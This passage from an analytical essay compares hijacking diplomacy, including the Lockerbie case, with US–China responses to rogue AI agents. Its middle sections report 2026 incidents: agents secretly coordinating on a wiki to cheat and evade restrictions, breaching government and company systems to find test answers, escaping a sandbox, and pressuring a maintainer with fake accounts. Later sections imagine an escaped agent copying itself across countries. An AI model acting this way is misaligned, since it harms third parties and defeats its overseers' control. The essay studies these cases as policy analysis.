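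Several judges wrote separate opinions that support Libya's reading of the treaty more than the vote suggests. Four members of the majority noted that, before the Council acted, Britain and the United States had been entitled to ask for the suspects and Libya had been entitled to refuse. Judge Shahabuddeen, who also voted with the majority, pointed out that Britain had demanded compensation before any trial. The demand implied that the suspects were guilty, which raised doubts about whether they would get an impartial trial in Britain either. The acting president, Shigeru Oda, thought the Council had acted in haste.

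Soon after the decision, Bortz (1992) argued that the Court had legitimately avoided a clash with the Council. That is correct, but the Court also let two permanent members of the Council change the rules during a lawsuit against them.

Six years later, on 27 February 1998, the Court ruled by 13 votes to 3 that it had jurisdiction over Libya's case against Britain, and by 12 to 4 that the claim was admissible. The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1998) explains that the sanctions resolutions came after Libya had filed its case, so they could not remove the Court's power to hear it. The judges left open whether those resolutions had made Libya's claims pointless. Hansard (1998) records that a British minister emphasised this open question in a written answer to Parliament the following week. Britain still risked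 a judgment that Libya had been within its rights under the convention.

### A Scottish court in the Netherlands

In August 1998 Britain and the United States accepted a compromise they had resisted for years. Scottish judges would try the two suspects under Scottish law, but in the Netherlands and without a jury. Libya would not have to send its citizens to either accuser, and Britain and the United States would not have to trust a Libyan court. Saudi Arabia and South Africa helped persuade the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to agree, and Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999. The Security Council then suspended its sanctions.

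The trial opened in May 2000 at Camp Zeist, a former air base near Utrecht. On 31 January 2001 three judges convicted Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, a Libyan intelligence officer, of murder and acquitted the other defendant, Lamin Khalifah Fhimah. In 2003 Libya formally accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim. The Security Council lifted the sanctions, and the parties withdrew the cases at the International Court of Justice, so that court never decided whether the Montreal Convention allowed Libya to keep the suspects at home.

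The 1971 rule was not enough to bring the men to a trial that both sides accepted. That took seven years of sanctions, a court designed for a single case and new intermediaries. Some of the six conditions still mattered. The Dutch site made it easier for Libya to comply, and the Saudi and South African envoys carried messages that Gaddafi was willing to believe. But the two sides could not separate the crime from their wider conflict, because that conflict was about the accusation against the Libyan government. Mutual losses had kept the United States and Cuba interested in an agreement; here, sanctions served that purpose.

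The criminal case is unfinished. Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud, whom American prosecutors accuse of building the bomb, has been in US custody since December 2022, more than a decade after Gaddafi's government fell. Prosecutors say he once confessed, but he denies making the bomb, according to BBC News' *Trial of Libyan accused of Lockerbie bombing delayed again*. Jury selection was due to begin in August 2026, but the judge postponed the trial two days beforehand because defence lawyers wanted to examine new evidence, according to Reuters' *Lockerbie bombing trial postponed by US judge days before start* (2026). The trial is now due to start in 2027 (Combs, 2026, *Lockerbie bombing suspect's trial to start in 2027*).

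## Incidents with AI agents in 2026 and how governments responded

In the Lockerbie case, everyone agreed that people had planted the bomb, and the dispute was about whether a government had sent them. In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into or misused other people's computer systems in several countries, apparently without anyone sending them to do it. The best-documented cases involved agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. These cases became public while the United States and China were preparing to talk about AI, so they offer some early evidence of how governments react to such agents.

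### A message board on a German wiki

The earliest of these cases began in May on DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Over roughly two months, OpenAI's agents edited it more than 15,000 times. While working on tests the company had set, they used the wiki's pages to share ways to cheat, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their activity. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents moved their messages to new ones.

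OpenAI did not make this public. Researchers led by Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Seetharaman and Satter reported the findings for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers that OpenAI sometimes uses. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI.

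Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks. The company acknowledged it the next day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In a statement that CTech quoted, OpenAI argued that the industry "does not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

The harm was small. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Other investigators soon found similar messages on other sites, including a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts teacher and web services run by universities in Tennessee and Toronto. Nolan (2026) reports at least 12 sites in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, while other investigators counted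 18 or 23.

The Nightingale researchers think OpenAI had given the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it. Reuters judged that their conduct on the additional sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. In the German case, however, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki itself a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts the site, blamed "the people and organizations behind" the agents and said OpenAI had not contacted him.

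### An Australian government portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal while researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI exercise. Services Australia, which handles welfare and health payments, ran the portal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agent reached public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

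The portal contained data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the agent did not reach individuals' medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and said his government had learned of it almost three months late. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that Albanese had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive and that Australia was checking its other systems. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted it should have informed the government sooner.

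On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face, describing the attack as the result of testing by OpenAI. OpenAI had still not told the Australian government about the intrusion into the Australian portal, which had happened five weeks earlier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

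Hugging Face runs a platform where researchers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, the model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking so that it could measure the full ability of the models it was testing.

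The agents were not supposed to access the internet or communicate with agents working on other tasks, but they found ways to do both. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke into its systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also took part.

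The scale of the attack only became clear in August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents went so far. The company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they thought the test also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the attack did not raise their scores.

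Some agents recognised that they might be going too far. One noted in its reasoning that attacking an unrelated company was "arguably unauthorized". When another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, a third posted a message telling it to proceed, with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and data. It notified law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack but did not know which model the system used.

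OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion at Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. A later update added that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, but OpenAI publicly identified the agents. If OpenAI had kept quiet, as it did about the wiki, investigators might have taken much longer to find out whose agents they were.

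Most of the public record also depends on OpenAI. It invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on a total of six days at the company's offices and covers events from 26 June to 13 July. The agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July and gained full control of one of its research clusters. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR work at OpenAI's discretion and want to stay on good terms with it. The researchers' investigation is still better evidence than the company's word alone, but OpenAI decided what they would investigate.

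### Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3

Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, also caused trouble in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

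The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. It also replayed the scenario and found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

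The operator in this case was a government. If the malicious code had damaged a system in a hostile country, that country's government could have said truthfully that a British government body had started the agent. Britain would then have had to persuade that government that nobody had ordered the attack.

There is less evidence about Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. Frontier Security, an American firm, reported that during cybersecurity testing the model exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep a model's actions away from other systems. Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) mentions the report briefly and describes no harm to outsiders. The report suggests that Chinese models can also get round their limits, but a single finding by a foreign security firm does not show how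 often they do.

### Which of these agents were rogue

| Case | Developer | Where the agents ran | Who was affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, from May | OpenAI | Apparently on Microsoft servers that OpenAI sometimes uses | The wiki's operator and the owners of other small sites | Nightingale's researchers |
| Australian portal, 18 June | OpenAI | In an internal OpenAI exercise | The Australian government | Albanese |
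| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | In OpenAI's research network | Hugging Face, OpenAI and the holders of several other accounts | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5, July | Anthropic | In a test by the UK AI Security Institute | The maintainer of a software project, though the institute reported no harm | The institute and Anthropic |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | In a cybersecurity test | Apparently nobody outside the test | Frontier Security |

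The agents in these cases all appear to have crossed some limit placed on them. To count as rogue, they must also have pursued ends that neither their developer nor their operator authorised. Whether they did is harder to decide, because most were still trying to complete a task they had been given. The agent in Australia was looking for information about medicine spending, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for test answers.

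The Hugging Face agents fit the definition best. According to OpenAI, some of them stopped working on their own tasks and, without being asked, began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This continued for days before the company understood what was happening. The wiki agents probably fit as well, although the harm was trivial, because the definition does not require harm. They kept an unauthorised channel going for about two months and tried to preserve it when a moderator intervened.

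The other three cases look more like brief breaches during tests or internal exercises. The Australian one is the hardest to classify, because entering a government system without permission is serious even if the agent was only looking for figures. The Hague Convention avoids this difficulty by defining hijacking by what a person does on board, whatever their purpose. A definition of rogue agents that likewise ignored purpose would probably include the Australian case.

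Even the Hugging Face agents had not escaped permanently, because they depended on OpenAI's computers. The company began stopping the test runs on 19 July, once it realised something was wrong. No agent in these cases seems to have kept running where its developer could not stop it. Governments therefore did not have to decide whether to shut down a foreign agent on their territory, whereas haven states had to decide what to do with a hijacker who had landed.

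### What governments did

No government appears to have called any of these incidents a hostile act by another state. Albanese blamed OpenAI and raised the matter with its chief executive. Australia's intelligence agency had likewise described the Hugging Face attack as the result of a company's testing.

The European Union treated the wiki as a regulatory matter. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most serious within two. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report about the wiki, but would not say when it had arrived. OpenAI may therefore have told European officials before it told the public, but it is unclear whether it met the deadline.

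No American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, as Nolan reported in September. Two Democrats in the House of Representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

The calm reaction is weak evidence of how rivals would behave. The Australian government was dealing with a company from an allied country, and the other people and organisations known to have been harmed were also mostly in the United States or countries friendly to it. Australia had no reason to think that the US government would send an AI agent to look up its spending on medicines. As with hijacking, the hard cases are likely to be incidents between enemies.

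China's reaction is more informative, because Chinese officials could have presented the attack on Hugging Face as an American operation. On 3 August the state-run magazine Beijing Review published a commentary, *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), that described the attack as a cyberattack by an autonomous agent "with no human direction" and called international collaboration necessary. It also mentioned reports that American forces had used AI in a military strike in Venezuela, and noted that the United States favours industry self-regulation while the European Union relies on law.

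The commentary claimed that Chinese AI security technology had "neutralized" the incident, which goes beyond Hugging Face's account. The company detected the intrusion with its own monitoring system. It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model helped investigators understand the attack, but Hugging Face does not credit it with stopping the agents. A commentary in a state magazine is not a government statement, but it would hardly have appeared if Beijing had wanted to accuse Washington of sending the agents.

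### What Washington proposed

The United States and China were then preparing for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September. On 5 September, Reuters reported plans for separate talks on AI in mid-September (*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, published in the Jerusalem Post). These would be the two countries' first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

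An anonymous source said that the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and that it had floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could help prevent such attacks. A White House official told Reuters that no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September. The proposals are therefore evidence of what American officials were considering, not an official offer.

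The phrase "AI-directed cyberattacks" could cover attacks by a rogue agent, a criminal gang or an intelligence service. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its model Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations. Monitoring might help both countries against rogue agents, but it could also expose operations that one of them had ordered. The reported proposals do not explain how the two sides would distinguish rogue agents' attacks from state operations.

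Asking laboratories to police themselves also required much less of governments than the Hague Convention did, because it left the main work to companies. This fitted the administration's wider policy. At meetings of the G20 group of major economies the same week, the United States urged other members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

American officials also wanted to complain about distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), an opinion article by Imran Khalid, points out that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable only fifteen days before K3 came out. One AI expert thought this was too little time to copy it. Moonshot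 credited K3 to its own design.

Khalid argues that the complaint could spoil talks on problems both governments face. Nixon kept hijacking separate from his other disputes with Castro, whereas this agenda put cooperation on cyberattacks next to a commercial dispute. Washington may have thought it could use the accusation to win concessions, but Khalid doubts that China would give up technological self-sufficiency in return.

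He also cites a report that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, was preparing to use Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. At the same time, according to Reuters, Washington worried that China might build a model that could match Mythos at cyberattacks. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should accept limits on a kind of weapon the United States was preparing to use.

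### What Beijing said

Before the talks, China asked for agreement on definitions. Khalid reports that its conditions were procedural and that a commentary account belonging to the state broadcaster published them. Publication there made the conditions more authoritative than an ordinary newspaper column but less binding than a diplomatic note.

China's main official text was its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September in Chinese and English. It warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for attention and vigilance over whether this could take AI beyond human control. Thorbecke thinks the English version was clearly meant for Western readers. The framework is strong evidence that the Chinese government does not regard loss of control as an American fantasy.

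Yet according to Thorbecke, Beijing has also dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering", because it sees calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back. She does not attribute the word to a particular official, so it is hard to judge how authoritative it is. A government can accept that AI might escape human control and still suspect that a rival is using the danger to protect its lead.

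Chinese companies have expressed their own views, which are not official policy. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were discussing. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to move faster before they could "also feel the risks". The Chinese AI company DeepSeek warned in a paper co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". If Xu is right, China may have suffered too little harm from its own agents to want strict rules, much as the United States had suffered too few hijackings in 1961.

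### The September summit and afterwards

Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The news from Australia broke during Xi's visit. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert, argues that the Australian case was the first to raise the prospect of AI systems taking hostile action without a political decision behind it. The attack on Hugging Face had already raised that prospect in July, although its victim was a company rather than a government.

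Xi told Trump, as he had said before, that "AI must be kept under human control". The summit produced a new channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Thorbecke. If both governments use it, they could quickly tell each other that an agent had escaped and that nobody had sent it. The channel resembles the Montreal Convention's duty to pass on warnings more than its duty to extradite or prosecute. It would help a government that wanted to cooperate, but would not by itself oblige any government to stop an agent or punish the people responsible.

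Thorbecke doubts that the channel will work well. During the Chinese spy balloon incident in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its counterparts on a crisis line, but Beijing declined the call. She also points out that such a channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and would prefer companies and researchers to share information directly.

The channel is weaker than the hijacking agreements in one respect, because a government may not know what an AI company's agents have done, whereas it would always notice a hijacked airliner landing on its territory. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia, an American ally, about the intrusion into its portal. If a company keeps an incident to itself, Washington and Beijing can report it only if their own agencies find out.

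American law may change this. In September Ryan promised congressional hearings if the Democrats won the House of Representatives. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that they won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. It predicts that AI will be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

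## Whether rogue AI agents would be a common nuisance or a rival's weapon

After the September summit, the White House said that American and Chinese officials would hold their next talks on AI by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 10 November, Scott Bessent was still describing the channel for urgent warnings as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Even if the channel worked, a government under attack would have to decide whether to believe a rival's claim that nobody had sent the agent.

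In four exercises that began in spring 2025, the research organisation RAND asked fifty players, 17 of them current or former American officials, to advise the president during a cyberattack of unknown origin (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the scenario, the attack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players said that if China was responsible, this was an act of war, and the United States would have to forestall further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread. They did not think the United States could do both.

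In the second half of each exercise, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world. In all four exercises they then called international cooperation vital, including cooperation with China. This is encouraging, but the organisers had told the players that the agents were uncontrolled. A real government might have only its rival's claim that this was so. The exercises also don't show what Chinese officials would do in the same position.

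### The case for a common interest

An agent that nobody sent has no particular reason to spare the country that built it. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own network as well as Hugging Face. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of an AI data company) argue more broadly that a state which loses control of its AI while racing for superiority endangers every other state. They imagine an agent that copies itself to scattered data centres, steals money to pay for larger projects and blackmails people who oppose it. North Korea already raises billions by hacking and stealing cryptocurrency, and they think a capable agent could improve on its methods.

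Such an agent would be worse for its host country than a hijacker was. A hijacker who had landed in Havana no longer endangered anyone in the air, but an agent could keep attacking from the servers hosting it, and might attack the host country next.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, as saying that the two countries don't need to trust each other before they set up a system for reporting AI incidents. He says they only have to acknowledge that they are both vulnerable. The hijacking agreement between Nixon and Castro supports his view, since neither trusted the other before or after it.

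Khalid proposes that the two governments agree on rules of conduct covering which kinds of civilian infrastructure are off limits and what each should do when an autonomous system does something neither ordered. He thinks this approach would take fewer resources than trying to hold back each other's technology, and says nobody has tried it.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A few states own those weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, whereas AI models cross borders through ordinary trade. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models' share of traffic grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September, and American companies use them too. An accident with a Chinese model could therefore begin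 inside an American firm, so neither country can protect itself just by being careful with its own models.

### The case for rivalry

Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe a world in which governments would find it very hard to believe in accidents. Their main idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear standoff. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights or quietly spoiling a model's training. They would then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities.

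Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to prevent many losses of control, because rivals would disable a reckless project before it got out of control. But they also point out that some kinds of sabotage leave few traces, and that training a model is so unpredictable that sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. If governments are sabotaging each other's models, officials who see an agent misbehave will have good reason to suspect an enemy. The sabotage might even have caused the misbehavior.

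They propose to reduce the danger by making each side's likely responses clear in advance and by opening data centres to inspection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers could protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten those projects only with bombs or missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

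Governments also want capable agents for themselves. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the idea of a voluntary pause in AI development partly because armed forces want the same hazardous abilities that would trigger it. Hijacking, by contrast, was of little use to the American or Soviet armed forces. An agent that can break into a hospital's computers can also break into a defence ministry's, so a government that denies sending one might well have had a motive to send it.

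The politics of AI make such denials harder to accept. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development on safety grounds and warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Lim and Kok report both episodes. Amodei's two positions are consistent, but a Chinese official reading both could easily conclude that American talk of safety was a way to stay ahead.

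### The six conditions applied to AI agents

Cooperation against hijacking depended first of all on both sides suffering losses, and rogue AI agents seem likely to meet that condition in the long run. For now the losses are unequal, and Beijing might treat the problem as an American one, as Moscow treated hijacking before 1970. Thorbecke doubts that this will last. China has nearly a thousand large language models, its companies are investing heavily in agents, and she thinks some of them will probably behave in troubling ways eventually. She also thinks Xi's wish to maintain order gives him a reason to cooperate.

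Countries might still try to avoid their share of the losses by making private deals with rogue agents, as some governments allegedly did with terrorist groups. A very capable agent running as many coordinated copies might be able to offer stolen secrets in exchange for computing power. A government that accepted would turn a common nuisance into its own weapon, though no agent is known to have offered such a deal.

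It is much harder to show that no government sponsored an AI agent than to show that none sponsored a hijacker. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates the questions of whose system carried out an attack, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and notes that answering one does not settle the others. Its evidence for who deployed a system is a documented authorisation naming the responsible unit or commander. A victim could rarely get such a document from a hostile government.

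In 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese spies used its model. Investigators who identified only the model would have traced the campaign to an American company. Now that American firms use Chinese models, investigators could just as easily trace an American firm's agent to a Chinese company.

It would be simple to write a definition that ignores motive, such as one covering any AI system that enters or damages computers in another country without permission. Governments accepted that approach for hijacking because they had little wish to hijack aircraft themselves, but this definition would forbid much of what their intelligence agencies do. If they exempted state operations, nobody could tell whether the rule applied to an attack without knowing who had ordered it, which is what the governments would be arguing about.

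Compliance could be easy in small cases, where a country might only have to disconnect one rented server. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends matching the response to the severity of the incident, and its measures for the worst cases include shutting down networks, denying the agent computing infrastructure and coordinating an international response. Closing part of its own network to save another country's would be a real sacrifice. Even after seeing an attack stop, the other side could not tell whether anyone had kept a copy of the agent.

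Governments would also struggle to separate the problem of rogue agents from their wider conflict. Nixon could discuss hijackers with Castro without discussing the American aircraft industry. But a developer might have to reveal how it built its model to explain what a rogue agent did, and AI models are one of the things the United States and China are competing over.

The United States and China have ways to pass messages to each other, but they are weak. According to Yang, the new channel is so far only an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun recommends named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, so that officials can establish facts and intentions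 early in a crisis. The RAND players also wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before they needed it. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks a system for reporting incidents would be easy to set up but is unsure whether the two governments would use it well.

Swiss diplomats could take days to carry a note between Washington and Havana because the hijacker stayed in one place. A rogue AI agent might copy itself to several more countries before officials had translated the first message.

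### A developer, a data centre and a hospital

Suppose a company in state A builds an agent that escapes its control. The agent rents servers in state B with stolen money, copies its model weights to them, and breaks into a hospital network in state C. Doctors lose access to patient records and the hospital turns ambulances away. A and C are rivals, and B trades with both. C's investigators trace the attack to B and recognise the model as one built in A, but they do not know that no government ordered the attack.

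The duties in the hijacking conventions can be translated into five steps for this case.

The three governments would need to define the prohibited act so that it covers an attack no matter who ordered it. Khalid's idea of protecting certain civilian infrastructure offers a way around the problem of espionage. They could agree that nobody's AI systems may disrupt a hospital, and leave attacks on ministries out of the rule. Such a rule would be narrower than the Hague Convention's definition of hijacking, and it would not cover an agent that was preparing to attack or one that had entered a power company's network but done nothing yet.

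**B isolates the system** by ordering the hosting company to disconnect the servers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that companies which supply computing power can suspend or restrict the hardware that a model needs to spread. This is less dangerous than storming an aircraft and could take only hours. But unlike an airliner, the agent can be in several places at once, and it may already have copies in a fourth country. B will also hesitate to switch off machines that the agent shares with banks or other hospitals. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention off-switches that several governments would control jointly, but these would not work on servers outside the arrangement.

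Investigators need to preserve the server's logs, the records of who paid for it and the contents of its memory. Cutting the power may destroy some of this evidence, but leaving the machine on may give the agent time to act. The model weights are also important evidence, but they are the source of the danger. The RAND players wanted to be able to capture and study rogue models, so B's security services would probably want the same. C will ask for a copy as the victim, and A will object to giving a rival one of its companies' models. B could let C's experts examine the weights on a disconnected machine in B, if A accepted even that.

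Restoring control of the hospital's network is mostly a matter of repairs. A's company will also want its model back, but returning a model is different from returning a hijacked aircraft. Algeria no longer had the airliner it returned to Delta in 1972, whereas B can keep a copy of the model's weights after sending them back to A.

B could delete the weights in front of inspectors, but they could not know whether someone had already made another copy. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using AI systems as inspectors, because these could examine secret code and report only whether a site was obeying the rules. They call the idea speculative, and any inspector, human or AI, can check only the computers it is allowed to see. Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose AI chips that report their location and need regular authorisation to keep running. These chips would make a hidden copy harder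 to use on a large scale, but would not prove that there was no such copy.

Even an honest government would have this difficulty, because the agent might have hidden a copy elsewhere in B without anyone knowing. If that copy attacked C a month later, C would naturally conclude that B had lied about the deletion.

**Hand over or investigate.** B has nobody to extradite, because the agent rented the servers itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that in other cases an agent may keep running after its owner dies, or its controllers may hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. The people most worth questioning are in A, at the company that lost control of the agent. But A would be investigating one of its most valuable firms, and C might trust the result no more than Britain trusted Libya to investigate the Lockerbie bombing.

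A could improve its position by warning the others early. A warning that arrived before the attack on the hospital would be good evidence of an accident, but one sent after C had identified A's model would look like an excuse. A's officials would need to know about an escaped agent before they could warn B and C. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes domestic rules under which AI companies would notify their government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and a government agency would then coordinate containment.

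### The value of a captured agent and the cost of mistakes

In the earlier model of two haven states, cooperation could last if δ, the weight a government gives to the next period, was at least b/c. Here, b is what a government gains by keeping an agent it should destroy or return, and c is the harm it suffers when its rival does the same.

A capable model can make b very large. A hijacker gave a government some propaganda value. With captured weights, which it might otherwise have had to steal, a government could study the model, copy its design or use it for its own attacks. Their value depends on the model. Anyone can already download an open model such as GLM-5.2, so nobody gains much by keeping a stray copy. Rivals should therefore find it easier to settle an accident involving an open model than one involving a secret research model, like the model that did most of the damage at Hugging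 Face. Captured weights also lose value as newer models replace them, which may tempt a government to use them quickly.

Mistakes make cooperation even harder. Suppose that in each period, even if both governments keep the arrangement, it collapses with probability p because one wrongly concludes that the other has hidden or sent an agent. If a government does cheat, the arrangement collapses with probability d, which is below 1 because a hidden copy may go undetected. After a collapse, neither side ever cooperates again.

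Cheating brings a gain of b at once but raises the chance of collapse from p to d. A working arrangement is worth (c − b)/(1 − δ(1 − p)) more to a government than a collapsed one. It will therefore keep its word only if

b ≤ δ(d − p)(c − b)/(1 − δ(1 − p))

which rearranges to

δ ≥ b/((d − p)c + (1 − d)b)

When cheating always comes to light and no government is wrongly blamed, d is 1 and p is 0, and the condition is again δ ≥ b/c. When a government is as likely to be blamed for keeping its word as for breaking it, d equals p and no δ below 1 meets the condition. The table uses invented numbers, with c set at 10. Clear evidence means d = 1 and p = 0, and doubtful evidence means d = 0.6 and p = 0.2.

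| Value of keeping the agent (b) | Lowest δ with clear evidence | Lowest δ with doubtful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, an open model | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 5, a useful secret model | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 8, a model far ahead of the government's own | 0.80 | None |

Doubtful evidence does little harm when the agent is nearly worthless, since most governments could still meet a threshold of 0.23. For the most valuable model, it rules out cooperation that patient governments could have sustained with clear evidence. Inspections would help by raising d, and a trusted channel for warnings by lowering p. Real governments could also forgive a first apparent breach, which would make mistakes less harmful but cheating more tempting.

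The calculation assumes that the two countries are alike, but they may not be. A country with few hospitals and banks online has a low c, so it has less to fear from its rival's refusal to cooperate. A country whose companies are far behind has a high b.

### Cybercrime as a closer comparison

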